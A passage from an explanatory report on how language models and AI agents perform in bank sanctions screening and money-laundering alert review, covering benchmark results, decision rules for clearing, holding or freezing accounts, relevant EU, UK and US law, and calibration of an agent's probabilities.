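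Allen and Hatfield also tested their proposed cascade, in which fast software settled pairs that scored below 45 or above 98 on string similarity and a language model judged the rest. The cascade cut running time by 45% with almost no loss of accuracy, but they chose the two cut-offs using the same data they tested it on.

The largest test on personal names used real records from Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports company that has to match the names on its customers' identity documents. Chourasia and colleagues, who work there, compared methods on 50,000 pairs of names that the company's staff had labelled. Edit distance was right 57.4% of the time and GPT-4o 85.4%. A small open model reached 99.02% after further training, first on splitting Indian names into their parts and then on matching them.

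The 85.4% is only modestly better than the roughly 80% that software would have scored by answering "same person" every time, since the published figures imply that about four in five of the pairs were true matches. The specialised training accounted for most of the difference in accuracy.

Dream11 no longer reviews unclear cases by hand, and leaves missed matches to customer service. That may be reasonable for a games company, where a missed match inconveniences an honest customer who can complain. Sanctions screening can't rely on complaints to catch missed matches, because the person wrongly let through has no reason to report the mistake.

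*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from real watchlist entries. OpenSanctions combines sanctions lists, registers of politicians and similar sources from 45 jurisdictions, and its analysts decide which entries describe the same person or company. The test contains 755,540 pairs of entries, each with the analysts' answer. In one pair, two people on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons have exactly the same name. OpenSanctions' rule-based software scored the match 0.98 out of 1, but the two have different fathers and national identity numbers.

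The best models score close to 100% on F1, the study's main measure, which combines the share of claimed matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. GPT-4o scored 99.0% and the rule-based software 91.3%, but answering "same" every time would score 87.0% because most of the pairs are true matches. The rates below, calculated from the published results, show false matches and missed matches separately to make the differences clearer.

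| Method | True matches missed | Different entities called the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based software | 0.6% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (open model) | 0.7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.3% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 3% |

The old software missed the fewest true matches of these five. OpenSanctions had deliberately set its threshold low so that analysts would see every plausible pair, which also produced many false matches. The models removed most of those false matches and missed only a few more true ones, except for Claude Opus 4.5, which missed 8%. It was one of the newest models in the test, so a bank can't assume that a newer model will be safer on this task. Its caution about declaring a match would suit a firm that mainly wants to avoid false accusations, but not one under strict liability.

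The models mainly made two kinds of mistake. They failed to match some names written in different scripts, and they treated small recording errors, such as a date one day out, as proof that two people were different. They did this even though they had been instructed to assume a match unless the records clearly conflicted.

The true miss rates could be nearly twice as high, because about 44% of the matching pairs may have been easy. The software had merged these pairs automatically as by-products of other matches. The models may also have seen some of these public records in training.

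OpenSanctions has since begun using language models for part of its merging work. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* describes one model that proposes a decision and another that looks for reasons to reject it. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case, two Austrian records had the same job title, deputy councillor, and a similarity score of 0.97, but one was for the village of Schlins and the other for Schruns. The model correctly kept them apart. OpenSanctions has also seen models wrongly conclude that a defence minister and a later prime minister must be different people because the jobs are so different. It gives no error rates for the set-up.

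Context like this helps only if the record contains it. The most detailed text a bank has about a customer is often its staff's notes, which can be poor evidence. Leaked notes about Nigel Farage, whose account closure prompted the FCA's review, mixed financial facts with insults. OpenSanctions warns that a model reading such notes may amplify their bias.

### Names in different scripts

Models do worse when names are in a script they know less well, and they can miss most true matches while rarely making false ones. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names belonged to the same person, using 601 people with an alias, birth name or pseudonym. When the question was in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recognised 35.1% of the true matches with names in Latin letters, but only 8.5% with the same people's names in Devanagari,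 the script used for Marathi and Hindi. In both scripts, it correctly rejected more than 98% of the pairs that named different people, mostly because it answered "no" to nearly everything.

Even 35.1% is low because a pseudonym may have nothing in common with the person's real name, and the model had no date of birth to compare.

In a second test, on names in the Malayalam script, the same model recognised only 5.3% of matches. Yet its internal scores were much better than its answers. Given a random match and a random non-match, it would score the match higher about 92.5% of the time, but its threshold for answering "yes" was far too high. On the Devanagari names, adding a single constant to its scores raised its average accuracy across matches and non-matches from 52.5%, close to guessing, to 87.9%. This correction did not close the whole gap between scripts.

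Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, had a much smaller gap, recognising 75.2% of matches in Devanagari and 82.0% in Latin letters. But in Devanagari it also wrongly matched about a third of the names that belonged to different people. All five models in the study were fairly small, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. They still show that a bank can't rely on one average accuracy figure for customers whose names come from many languages.

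String matching needs even more help when names are in different scripts. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) combines string scores with language-model scores to link records. In that paper, the string methods rarely agreed with the combined judgement unless the software first converted the names to Latin letters. Without that conversion, the combined system lost at most about three points of F1 because it relied more on the language models.

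### Clearing sanctions alerts under a written policy

To resolve an alert, a level 1 reviewer has to apply the bank's policy as well as recognise the name. Under that policy, a wrong clearance is far worse than an unnecessary escalation. Huyut tested the whole decision, and registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models on the study's data.

The test had 12,200 synthetic customers, of whom 1,200 were people on the British or EU sanctions lists, with their names written in various ways. Half of these 1,200 had a date of birth that matched the list, and half had a small discrepancy that reviewers were supposed to ignore under the policy, such as a swapped day and month. The other 11,000 customers were not on either list. Some shared a listed person's name but not the date of birth, some shared the date of birth and had a similar-looking surname, and the rest represented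 a general population.

Huyut tested three open models that a bank could run on its own computers. For each alert, the models received the policy, the customer's details and the full list entry. Huyut compared their results with those of a rule that cleared a customer only if the dates of birth conflicted. The counts of misses below exclude some faulty test cases.

| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared | Innocent customers sent to level 2, per 1,000 screened |
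|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0 of 1,097 | 24.4 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 21 of 1,097 (1.9%) | 16.9 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 24 of 1,097 (2.2%) | 7.0 |
| gemma-4-31b | 17 of 1,097 (1.5%) | 0.6 |

The models saved work mainly on customers who shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different surname. The date rule escalated all of them because it couldn't compare names.

The faulty cases changed the study's conclusion about safety. Huyut had decided in advance that a model would count as acceptably safe if its miss rate was no more than two percentage points above the rule's, allowing for chance. All three models passed. Huyut then noticed that the rule had missed some listed people. This should have been impossible, because no listed person was supposed to have a conflicting date.

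A bug in the program that created the small date discrepancies affected 21 listed customers. When changing one digit produced an impossible day, or one after the 28th, the program set the day to the 18th, which in some cases was too far from the real date to count as a small discrepancy. The rule correctly cleared the affected customers it was applied to, but the analysis counted them as misses. The models escalated customers they should have cleared under the policy, and the analysis counted those escalations as correct.

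Without those 21 customers, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed the safety test. Their miss rates were still only 1.5 to 2.2 points above the rule's, but the statistical uncertainty reached 2.5 to 3.2 points. Huyut was clearly right to exclude these customers, because they did not meet the study's own definition of a small discrepancy, though he did so after seeing the results, which normally weakens a finding. The bug had also shown up in the pilot, where the rule missed 1.8% of listed people, but Huyut did not investigate it then.

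The models made different mistakes. Most of the DeepSeek model's misses came from treating small date discrepancies as conflicts, although the policy listed them as exceptions. Gemma's most common error was treating a reordered or mistyped name as a different name. In 17 of its 24 misses, the Qwen model described the name and date correctly but cleared the customer when those findings required escalation, so a reviewer who read only its reasons would have found nothing wrong.

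Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how rare listed customers are. The bank in the earlier example had about 10,000 false alerts and 9.5 true ones. If Huyut's rates applied there, the date rule would send about 1,800 innocent customers to level 2, and Gemma would send about 40. Using Gemma would therefore spare many people a delay, but it would wrongly clear a listed customer about once in every seven such rounds of screening, and a bank under strict liability might refuse that risk. These estimates are rough, because a real bank would have a different mix of namesakes and near-names.

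The initial filter, which used fuzzy matching, missed more listed people than any of the models did, raising no alert on 6.9% of them. Adding a second filter, which used a language model to turn each name into a list of numbers and then compared the lists, reduced this to 5.1%. The second filter helped more with Turkish spellings of Russian names than with Turkish spellings of Arabic names, of which the two filters together still missed 26%.

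Huyut ran the models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and larger models might do better. None of the sanctions tests here covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Judging behaviour and news reports

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tested language models on synthetic money-laundering alerts, most from a dataset modelled on a Danish bank's records.

In the simplest version, the model received a summary of the alert and some of the transactions. In the second, it also received the bank's policy, customer records and similar past cases, and had to cite a piece of evidence for each claim. The full version also tested the model's explanation by removing or changing a fact it cited as a reason, then checking whether the decision and the reasons changed accordingly.

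| Method | Escalated alerts that were suspicious | Suspicious alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% |
| Statistical model of each alert | 42% | 66% |
| Statistical model of the payment network | 46% | 71% |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% |
| Language model with evidence | 49% | 73% |
| Language model with evidence and checks | 53% | 75% |

The language model alone was worse than both statistical models on both measures. With evidence, it did slightly better than either, and adding the checks improved its results a little more. Even the full system failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts, and nearly half of its escalations were false positives.

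Evidence made more difference to the quality of the explanations. When the model worked alone, 62% of its citations referred to real evidence, and its rate of invented policy claims was 14%. With evidence and checks, these figures were 98% and 2%. An investigator could verify such explanations much more easily. But Torres and colleagues do not name the models they used, and the checks relied on a separate rule set or trained scoring model, which may account for some of the improvement.

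*ReguSim* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated surveillance of share trading. The best language models scored below a conventional model trained on labelled examples and given matching evidence.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a system that the Singaporean bank OCBC runs to detect money mules. A statistical model does the detection, scoring 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week using about 280 measures of payments, accounts and connections. Analysts have time to investigate about 100 of those cases. The language model only turns the ten strongest reasons for each score into a written explanation, so the rise in yield from 61% to 89%, described earlier, is mainly evidence for the statistical model.

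In a test on past cases, the statistical model gave about 82% of the known mules a high enough score to reach an analyst. The true share is probably lower, because the test covered only cases that someone had reviewed. Independent evaluators rated the language model's explanations of 20 alerts 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for completeness. The models in that test sometimes exaggerated a factor's contribution to the score, occasionally by ten times. OCBC's analysts make the final decisions, so they have a chance to catch such errors.

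Banks also search the news for reports that link a customer to crime, but a common name can bring up stories about someone else. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built an agent that reads the top ten search results for a name. It judges whether each page is about the right person and how serious the allegations are, then gives a risk score from 0 to 1.

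Across three models, computer scientists had average scores of 0.02 to 0.03, and people on the American sanctions list had average scores of 0.73 to 0.86. The gap is wide, but the test was easy because well-known researchers, unlike most bank customers, have plenty of harmless web pages about them, and pages about a sanctioned person often mention the sanctions. People on regulators' warning and enforcement lists, a more realistic test, averaged only 0.17 to 0.18.

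Chernakov and colleagues report averages instead of error rates, so a bank couldn't tell how many innocent customers would get a high score. They acknowledge that the agent can confuse people who share a name, reads only English sources, and gives old stories the same weight as new ones.

### A stronger model tracing stolen money

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the strongest model in any of these studies, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a different task, tracing stolen cryptocurrency. The model received a few known transfers from each of 24 real cases, most of them thefts, and had to find the rest of the money's path. It chose which accounts to look up, which direction to follow the money and when to stop.

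On average, 81% of the transfers the model named were part of the case, and it found 60% of the case's transfers. But in one case only 49 of the 648 transfers it named belonged to the case, and in another only 51 of 333 did. In the three largest cases, it was usually right about the transfers it named but found less than 2% of the total. The researchers ran each case only once, and their records of the true path may be incomplete.

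The two cases with hundreds of wrong transfers should worry any bank that wants to freeze accounts based on such a trace. Thai banks suspended shopkeepers' accounts because stolen money had passed through them, and an agent that adds hundreds of unrelated payments to a trail could lead a bank to suspend the accounts of people with no connection to the theft. These results cover only tracing and don't measure how well the same model would judge whether a customer is a person on a sanctions list.

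### What suits a rule and what suits a model

A fixed rule should compare dates of birth. In Huyut's test, the models described the relationship between two dates correctly in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts, which is impressive for a language model but worse than simple code. Every policy also has to define which small discrepancies to ignore, and a programmer can write that definition into the rule. A fixed rule should also compare identity numbers, which would have separated the two people on Pakistan's list.

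Judging names suits a language model better, because it depends on knowing which spellings are variants of the same name. Language models also suit questions of context, such as whether two job descriptions could belong to one career, though only a handful of examples support this. The results favour using a statistical model to spot suspicious patterns among thousands of accounts, and a language model to gather evidence and explain the alert.

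For sanctions alerts, Huyut suggests having a rule compare the dates and the model judge only the name. The bank would clear a customer on the name alone only if the model was confident and the name wasn't close to a respelling of the listed one. Software would also stop any clearance that contradicted the model's stated assessment.

Nobody has tested this combination, but Huyut's breakdown of the misses gives a rough idea of what it might achieve. If the date rule and the contradiction check had prevented every miss of those two kinds and caused no new ones, Qwen would have missed 1 of the 1,097 listed people, DeepSeek 3 and Gemma 11. Gemma saved the most work but also made the most mistakes about names, and the combination would still rely on it to judge names. The extra caution about respellings might catch some of those mistakes, but would also send more innocent customers to level 2.

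The date rule would not resolve the alert for the shop owner whose 4,200 euros are on hold, so the decision would depend on the name. If the model was confident that the two names were different, the bank could release the payment within seconds. If they looked like two spellings of one name, a more accurate model would not help, and someone would have to find another fact about the owner or the listed person.

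## Choosing whether to clear, ask, hold or freeze

A bank has to act on an unresolved alert before anyone knows whether it is real. One simple rule is to compare the expected harm from a miss with that from a wrong freeze, but a bank that followed it would freeze people who are almost certainly innocent. The best choice usually changes if the bank can also hold one payment for a day and ask the customer a question.

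The law limits this choice. A bank must freeze the funds of a confirmed sanctions target, and in some countries it needs official consent to handle money it suspects comes from crime.

### When freezing beats clearing

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real case, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a wrong freeze. Both costs should include the harm to everyone affected, not just the bank. If correct decisions cost nothing, clearing has an expected cost of *pM* and freezing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Freezing is therefore cheaper when

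*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a real case is as bad as a wrong freeze, the bank should freeze only when a real case is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to a 10% probability.

The case of the shop owner with 4,200 euros on hold shows how the rule works when misses are very serious. The invented bank with a million customers has 9.5 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so the odds that any one alert is true are 1 to 1,053. Suppose the matching birth year is 30 times as likely if the owner is the listed person as if the owner is someone else. The odds become 30 to 1,053, so *p* is 30/1,083, or about 2.8%. The earlier estimate of one in 22 was higher because it assumed that birth years were evenly spread.

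Now suppose that a miss is 500 times as harmful as a wrong freeze. The threshold for freezing is then 1/501, or 0.2%, and the owner's probability of being the listed person is far above it. The bank would freeze the account, even though 35 out of every 36 customers in the same position (97%) would be innocent.

This result depends heavily on *M*, which nobody has measured. At 2.8%, freezing is better than clearing whenever a miss is more than about 35 times as bad as a wrong freeze. On the same evidence, a bank that put *M* at 20 would clear the owner, and one that put it at 500 would freeze the account.

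### Why a short hold usually wins

Suppose the bank can instead hold the payment for one day and ask the owner for identification, at a cost of 0.05*F*. If this check were always right, the total cost would be 0.05*F*, compared with 0.97*F* for an immediate freeze. But real checks are sometimes wrong, so assume that 1% of listed people pass with false papers and that 2% of innocent people fail and have their accounts frozen.

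| Choice | Expected cost if a miss costs 500*F* | Expected cost if a miss costs 20*F* |
|---|---|---|
| Clear at once | 13.9*F* | 0.55*F* |
| Freeze at once | 0.97*F* | 0.97*F* |
| Hold for a day, ask, then decide | 0.21*F* | 0.07*F* |

The hold has the lowest total in both columns, so the bank can choose it without first settling how heavily to weigh a miss. With *M* at 500*F*, the hold itself adds 0.05*F* to the total, wrong freezes after the check add 0.02*F*, and listed people who pass the check add 0.14*F*. If more than about 6.5% of listed people could pass the check, freezing at once would again be the better choice.

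The question therefore must be one that a listed person would struggle to answer well. To lower the probability that the owner is the listed person from 2.8% to the 0.2% threshold, the answer must be at least 14 times as likely to come from an innocent person as from the listed one. A utility bill would not do that. Nor would a birth certificate that only confirmed the owner's full date of birth, because the list entry gives only the year. If the entry also names a birthplace, a passport showing a different one could be enough.

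Holds that each do little harm can still add up. If the bank held a payment for a day after each of its 10,000 false alerts, the total harm would be 500*F*, the same as from 500 wrong freezes. The bank could avoid much of this, because it already has enough information to clear many of those customers. It should ask the customer only when its own records can't supply the missing fact.

### A ladder of actions

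The same reasoning applies to a wider range of actions. The proposed ladder below lists them from least to most severe.

| Action | What the customer can still do | What is hard to undo | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Everything | Money that has reached a criminal or a listed person | The evidence rules out a real case, or makes one very unlikely |
| Clear and watch | Everything | The same, for any payment made in the meantime | A weak laundering pattern that later payments could confirm or dispel |
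| Ask while money moves | Everything | The same, and a guilty customer now has a warning | A missing fact, with little at stake if money leaves |
| Hold one amount | Use the rest of the account | Little, if the hold is short | One suspect payment and a question that someone can answer soon |
| Limit the account | Make essential payments | Lost sales and delayed bills | Evidence that concerns the whole account |
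| Freeze | Nothing | Missed rent, unpaid staff, lost housing | A legal duty, or strong evidence about this customer |
| Close | Look for another bank | The loss of the relationship, and perhaps of banking altogether | A lasting risk that the bank can't manage |

The bank should choose the mildest action that keeps the suspect money in place while staff look for the missing fact. A suspicious activity report doesn't restrict anyone by itself, so the bank should decide separately whether to file one and whether to restrict the customer. It can then tell the authorities about a weak suspicion without cutting off the customer.

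Firms checking for money laundering already commonly clear payments and monitor them afterward. The Electronic Money Association, a trade body for payment firms in the EU, says in its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) that most firms monitor transactions mainly after payment. It argues that checking everything beforehand would delay legitimate payments, especially instant ones, and that some patterns appear only after several payments. The association has an interest in lighter obligations, but both points are sound for laundering. They don't apply to sanctions, where a single completed payment can break the law.

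Holding one amount, as Thai banks agreed to do in 2025, suits cases where only particular money is suspect. After a sanctions alert, it could let breaches through, because if the shop owner really is the listed person, every other payment from the account is a breach too. The bank could reduce this risk by asking its question within hours and stopping large or unusual transfers until the answer arrives.

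When the bank has to limit a whole account, it can keep essential payments open. EU sanctions law lets national authorities release even a listed person's money for food, rent, medicine, taxes and utility bills. A customer who merely resembles a listed person should be able to pay for at least these things. For a suspected money mule, a modest weekly allowance would cover groceries and travel while limiting what a criminal could take out.

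An AI agent could take the milder actions alone but would need a human's approval to freeze or close an account. That would keep a fault in the agent from causing thousands of freezes in an afternoon, as an automated filter could at Bank of America.

### Time limits and customers with little money

A hold becomes more harmful the longer it lasts. If harm grew in proportion to time, at 0.05*F a day, a hold would do as much harm as a wrong freeze after twenty days. Harm probably grows faster than that, because a missed payment leads to late fees, and later to a cut-off phone or an eviction notice. If it grew with the square of the time, starting from the same harm on the first day, a hold would do as much harm as a wrong freeze after four and a half days, and five times as much after ten. The eleventh day would add 21 times as much harm as the first.

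A hold that was justified on Monday may be unjustified by Friday, even if nobody has learned anything new about the customer. Each day, the reviewer should compare the harm of holding for another day with what the bank expects to learn in that time. Another day may be worthwhile if the customer has promised to bring a passport tomorrow, but not if the case is sitting in a queue, because the wait then adds harm without producing any evidence.

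The rules for a hold should also specify what happens when its deadline passes. If no official order prevents release, a hold for suspected fraud or laundering could lapse unless a named person renews it and records the reason. Automatic release would be unsafe for an unresolved sanctions match, since the payment might be illegal. Those cases should go to a more senior reviewer and to the front of the queue when the deadline passes.

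The Electronic Money Association found a gap of this kind in draft guidelines from AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. The draft provides for a "temporary" suspension of transactions when a customer has not supplied requested documents, but doesn't define how long it may last. The association warned of prolonged restrictions and asked for timeframes that depend on the risk and on what is missing. That flexibility is reasonable, but without a maximum duration, customers could still face prolonged restrictions.

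How much harm a hold does also depends on the customer. Losing access to 4,200 euros for a week is a nuisance for a shop with 60,000 in the bank, but a crisis for one with 5,000 and wages due on Friday. The bank's own records often show the balance, the usual rent date and the size of the payroll. An agent could use those facts to handle the most urgent cases first instead of working through alerts in order of arrival.

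Using a higher threshold for poorer customers, to reflect the greater harm a wrong freeze can do them, would make their accounts more useful to criminals, because mule recruiters look for people who are short of money. If a wrong freeze did 20 times the usual harm, for example, the threshold in the shop owner's case would rise from 0.2% to 3.8%, and the two-option rule would clear the payment. Keeping essential payments open and working faster protects poor customers without creating that loophole.

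### What the law already decides

When a sanctions match is confirmed, the bank must freeze the funds without weighing the consequences. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to freeze the funds of people on UN terrorism lists "without delay", ideally within hours of the listing. EU and American law also require banks to freeze, or "block", the property of people on their own lists.

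Under strict liability, missing a true match has more serious consequences for a firm. The effect is smaller in the EU, where sanctions regulations excuse a firm that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking them. An unresolved alert weakens that excuse because it gives the firm a reason to suspect, so the shop owner's bank still can't ignore the alert.

OFAC's steps for checking a possible match clear some alerts quickly. America's Credit Unions' *We have a hit on the OFAC List. Now what?* describes an older version of these steps, in which a match isn't valid if one name belongs to a person and the other to a company, or if only one of two or more names is the same, such as the surname.

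If the bank lacks many of the details that list entries often give, such as a passport number or place of birth, OFAC tells the reviewer to "go back and get more information" before comparing again. In the current version, OFAC places the steps within each firm's own procedures. For the shop owner, the older steps lead to a request for information, as does the cost calculation.

The rules for suspected laundering are different, and they vary by country. In Britain, a bank that suspects it is dealing with criminal property commits an offence if it goes ahead with the transaction without consent from the National Crime Agency. The courts define suspicion broadly, as a possibility that is "more than fanciful". The agency has seven working days to answer, and the bank may proceed if it hears nothing in that time. If the agency refuses, the bank must wait up to 31 more days while investigators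 decide whether to seek a court order, and a court can extend that wait by up to 186 days.

British law now eases these waits by allowing some responses between clearing and freezing. Since January 2024 a bank may let a customer use the rest of an account as long as it keeps back an amount equal to the suspected funds. When running an account, it may also process a transaction involving less than £3,000 of suspected money without asking for consent. A bank that freezes a whole account over one suspect deposit therefore often does more than the law requires.

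Under EU rules that apply from July 2027, a bank must report a suspicious transaction before carrying it out. If the authorities don't instruct it otherwise within three working days, the bank may assess the risk and proceed. A companion directive lets the authorities suspend a transaction for up to ten working days, or an account for up to five. American law has no comparable waiting period, and filing a suspicious activity report doesn't by itself require the bank to stop a payment.

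Britain gives banks a specific power to hold payments when they suspect fraud. A domestic transfer must normally arrive by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, a bank may take up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer and needs the time to contact the customer or a third party. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless that would be unlawful, and must cover any interest or charges the delay causes. A bank can therefore hold a payment on modest evidence, but only for a limited time, and it pays part of the cost if its suspicion is wrong.

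BDO (2026), an accountancy firm, explains that a law taking effect by January 2027 will require American issuers of payment stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, to have the technical ability to block, freeze and "burn" (destroy) them. The law ties burning to a lawful order, and no estimate of *p* could justify leaving it to an agent's judgement.

### Why firms fear misses more than wrong freezes

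The authorities have punished missed violations much more heavily than wrong freezes. In October 2026 the US Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America for failures in its money-laundering and sanctions controls. *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (Wiseman and Amiri, 2026) ranks this third in the Treasury's history, behind settlements of about $4 billion with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and $3 billion with TD Bank. Bank of America's fines over the frozen benefit cards came to $225 million, though it also had to compensate cardholders.

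The headline figure can mislead. MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* reports that the OCC's $750 million penalty counts towards the $1.2 billion that FinCEN imposed, rather than adding to it. FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau that administers American money-laundering law. Very little of the money relates to strict liability. OFAC's settlement over apparent sanctions violations was $11.6 million, about 1% of the total.

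Most of the penalty was for failing to monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) describes a monitoring system that did not properly cover trillions of dollars of transactions. The bank had known for years that it was not passing potentially suspicious activity to investigators. It also admitted wilfully breaking the law. According to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026), it reported more than $5 billion of suspicious transactions late. It must now search for others it missed.

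The bank needed to monitor the transactions, escalate the suspicious ones and file its reports on time. Freezing more customers' accounts would not have fixed these failures. An agent built to avoid such penalties should therefore escalate and report thoroughly, but it has little reason to freeze quickly.

Fear of missing a real case can still shape individual decisions. TD Bank's settlement with FinCEN included a $1.3 billion penalty and four years under an independent monitor, and compliance staff at other banks have probably noticed. An analyst may have to explain to a regulator why they cleared a customer later exposed as a launderer, but may never hear about the harm caused by freezing an innocent customer's account.

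The law adds to this imbalance by protecting firms that restrict or report people in good faith. EU sanctions regulations protect a firm from liability if it freezes funds in the honest belief that the law requires it, unless someone proves negligence. The main American sanctions statute protects good-faith compliance, and a separate law protects banks from lawsuits over their suspicious activity reports. These protections are justified because banks might otherwise hesitate to freeze a terrorist's money or report a powerful customer, but they also mean that the customer bears much of the harm from an honest mistake.

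Under the threshold formula, if the bank bore all the harm from a miss but only a tenth of the harm from a wrong freeze, its threshold would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%. A name match alone, with odds of 1 to 1,053, gives a probability of about 0.1%. If the only choices were to clear the alert or freeze the account, the bank would then freeze, although it would clear the alert if it counted the customer's full harm.

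An agent trained on a bank's past decisions could learn this bias even if nobody chose it. The bank should therefore set *F* explicitly, counting the customer's losses as well as its own complaint costs. Regulators can encourage this by making banks pay for wrongful restrictions, as the British rule on delayed payments does on a small scale.

### Whether FinCEN's 2026 proposal would change this

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would make American regulators more tolerant of small failures in anti-money-laundering controls. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a bank that has set up a proper programme would generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. Banking regulators would usually have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant supervisory action. Banks would focus more on riskier customers and less on others.

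The programme rules were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The comment period had closed on 9 June, and in August BDO reported that FinCEN had set no target date for a final rule. The Federal Reserve issued its own version in July, without the 30-day notice to FinCEN. Banks would have about twelve months to comply once a final rule appeared.

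If adopted, the rule could modestly reduce banks' fear of an isolated miss. A bank could let an agent clear low-risk laundering alerts, accept that a few of those decisions would be wrong, and point to a sound programme if an examiner objected. In *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), the law firm Orrick doubts that financial institutions would change much. It notes that existing guidance already calls for controls that reflect risk, that the proposal does not define key terms such as "in all material respects", and that banking regulators have their own powers.

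The proposal would also leave the largest penalties in place. Bank of America's failures lasted for years and affected trillions of dollars of transactions, so they would almost certainly count as systemic. The proposal would not relax strict liability for sanctions either, which comes from different laws.

The proposal would have even less effect on wrong freezes. FinCEN's statement that banks should base account closures on real risks, not outside pressure, could discourage some de-risking. But the summary of the proposal describes no compensation for wrongly restricted customers, no time limit on holds and no right of appeal. The proposal would lower *M* a little for the bank and leave the bank's share of *F* about the same.

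The proposal would also encourage banks to use AI. When deciding on enforcement, FinCEN's director would consider whether a bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that show its programme is effective. According to Orrick, adopting them responsibly would not by itself increase a bank's enforcement risk. The listed factors include whether a bank gives law enforcement useful information, but not how many innocent people it restricts. A bank could therefore get credit for an agent that finds more suspects even if it also freezes more innocent customers' accounts, unless examiners choose to ask about both.

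### Whether expected cost should decide

Many people would object to the two-option rule even if its numbers were correct. The shop owner has done nothing suspicious, and the only evidence against them is a name and a birth year. The bank could use the formula to justify freezing almost anyone by making *M* large enough. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means harming an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, the threshold is 91%, compared with 0.2% for the shop owner.

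Blackstone's ratio is too strict a standard for a freeze, because a freeze is not a conviction. Police may arrest a suspect on much weaker evidence than a court needs to convict. But they need grounds for suspecting that particular person, and the arrest comes with deadlines and a right to challenge it. A freeze based on a resemblance, with no end date, has none of these protections and can cause someone to lose their home.

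Expected cost also doesn't account for who bears the harm. A customer whose common name matches one on a sanctions list may trigger an alert on every foreign payment, and twenty one-day holds would harm that person as much as one wrong freeze. OFAC describes a partial remedy called a "false hit list", which records people whom a firm has thoroughly reviewed and found not to be sanctions targets. The software then suppresses the same alert so that it no longer stops the customer's payments. The bank has to recheck these clearances when the customer's details or the sanctions list change, or it could allow payments by someone who has since become a target.

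The main reply to the objection is that delay helps criminals. A launderer who is asked for documents may empty the account before answering, and a bank that waits for certainty shifts the harm to the victims, who are also innocent.

This is a strong argument against asking questions while suspect money can still be moved, but a much weaker one against holding that money first and asking afterwards. A fraud victim's transfer can still be recovered during a four-day hold, and the shop owner's 4,200 euros can't reach anyone while the bank checks a birthplace. Freezing the rest of the account adds protection only if the other money is also suspect or the customer is the listed person. In the invented example, that is true of one customer in 36.

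A reasonable compromise would be to decide short holds by expected cost but set a stricter test for freezes. Unless the law required a freeze, the bank would freeze an account only when evidence about that particular customer made it more likely than not that the case was real, and a human had agreed. With weaker evidence, it would hold the suspect amount, limit unusual transfers and keep investigating. But some listed people and criminals would move other money in the meantime, and under strict liability the bank could be penalised for it. No public study has measured how often that would happen or compared it with the harm the avoided freezes would have done.

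The compromise also depends on the accuracy of *p*. If the agent reports 2.8% for customers whose true chance is 28%, the bank will release payments it should have stopped. The bank can't correct for this by changing the threshold if it doesn't know about the error.

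## Recognising uncertainty and handing a case to a human

The probability an agent gives that an alert is real is useful only if it matches how often such alerts turn out to be real. Sanctions matches are so rare that a useless agent can score very well on the usual tests, and language models' stated confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. A bank can't solve this by sending every doubtful case to a human, because reviewers have limited time and tend to agree with the agent.

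### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, a bank can use a reliability table, which groups past alerts by the probability the agent gave them and compares each probability with the share of that group that turned out to be real. This one covers 1,000 invented money-laundering alerts.

| Probability the agent gave | Alerts | Real cases | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 1% |
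| 10% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| 50% | 100 | 45 | 45% |

The agent's estimates are accurate for alerts it rates at 1% and fairly accurate for those it rates at 50%, but alerts it rates at 10% are real twice as often as it predicts. If the bank escalated only alerts rated above 15%, it would clear all the alerts rated at 10%, including the one in five that are real.

The Brier score summarises the agent's performance in one number. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all alerts, where *p* is the agent's probability that an alert is a real case and *y* is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is 0. A real case rated at 10% adds 0.81 to the sum before averaging, while an innocent one adds 0.01. This agent scores 0.082. An agent that gave every alert a probability of 11.1%, the overall rate of real cases, would score 0.099, so this agent is only modestly better than one that can't tell the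 alerts apart.

### Why rare cases mislead

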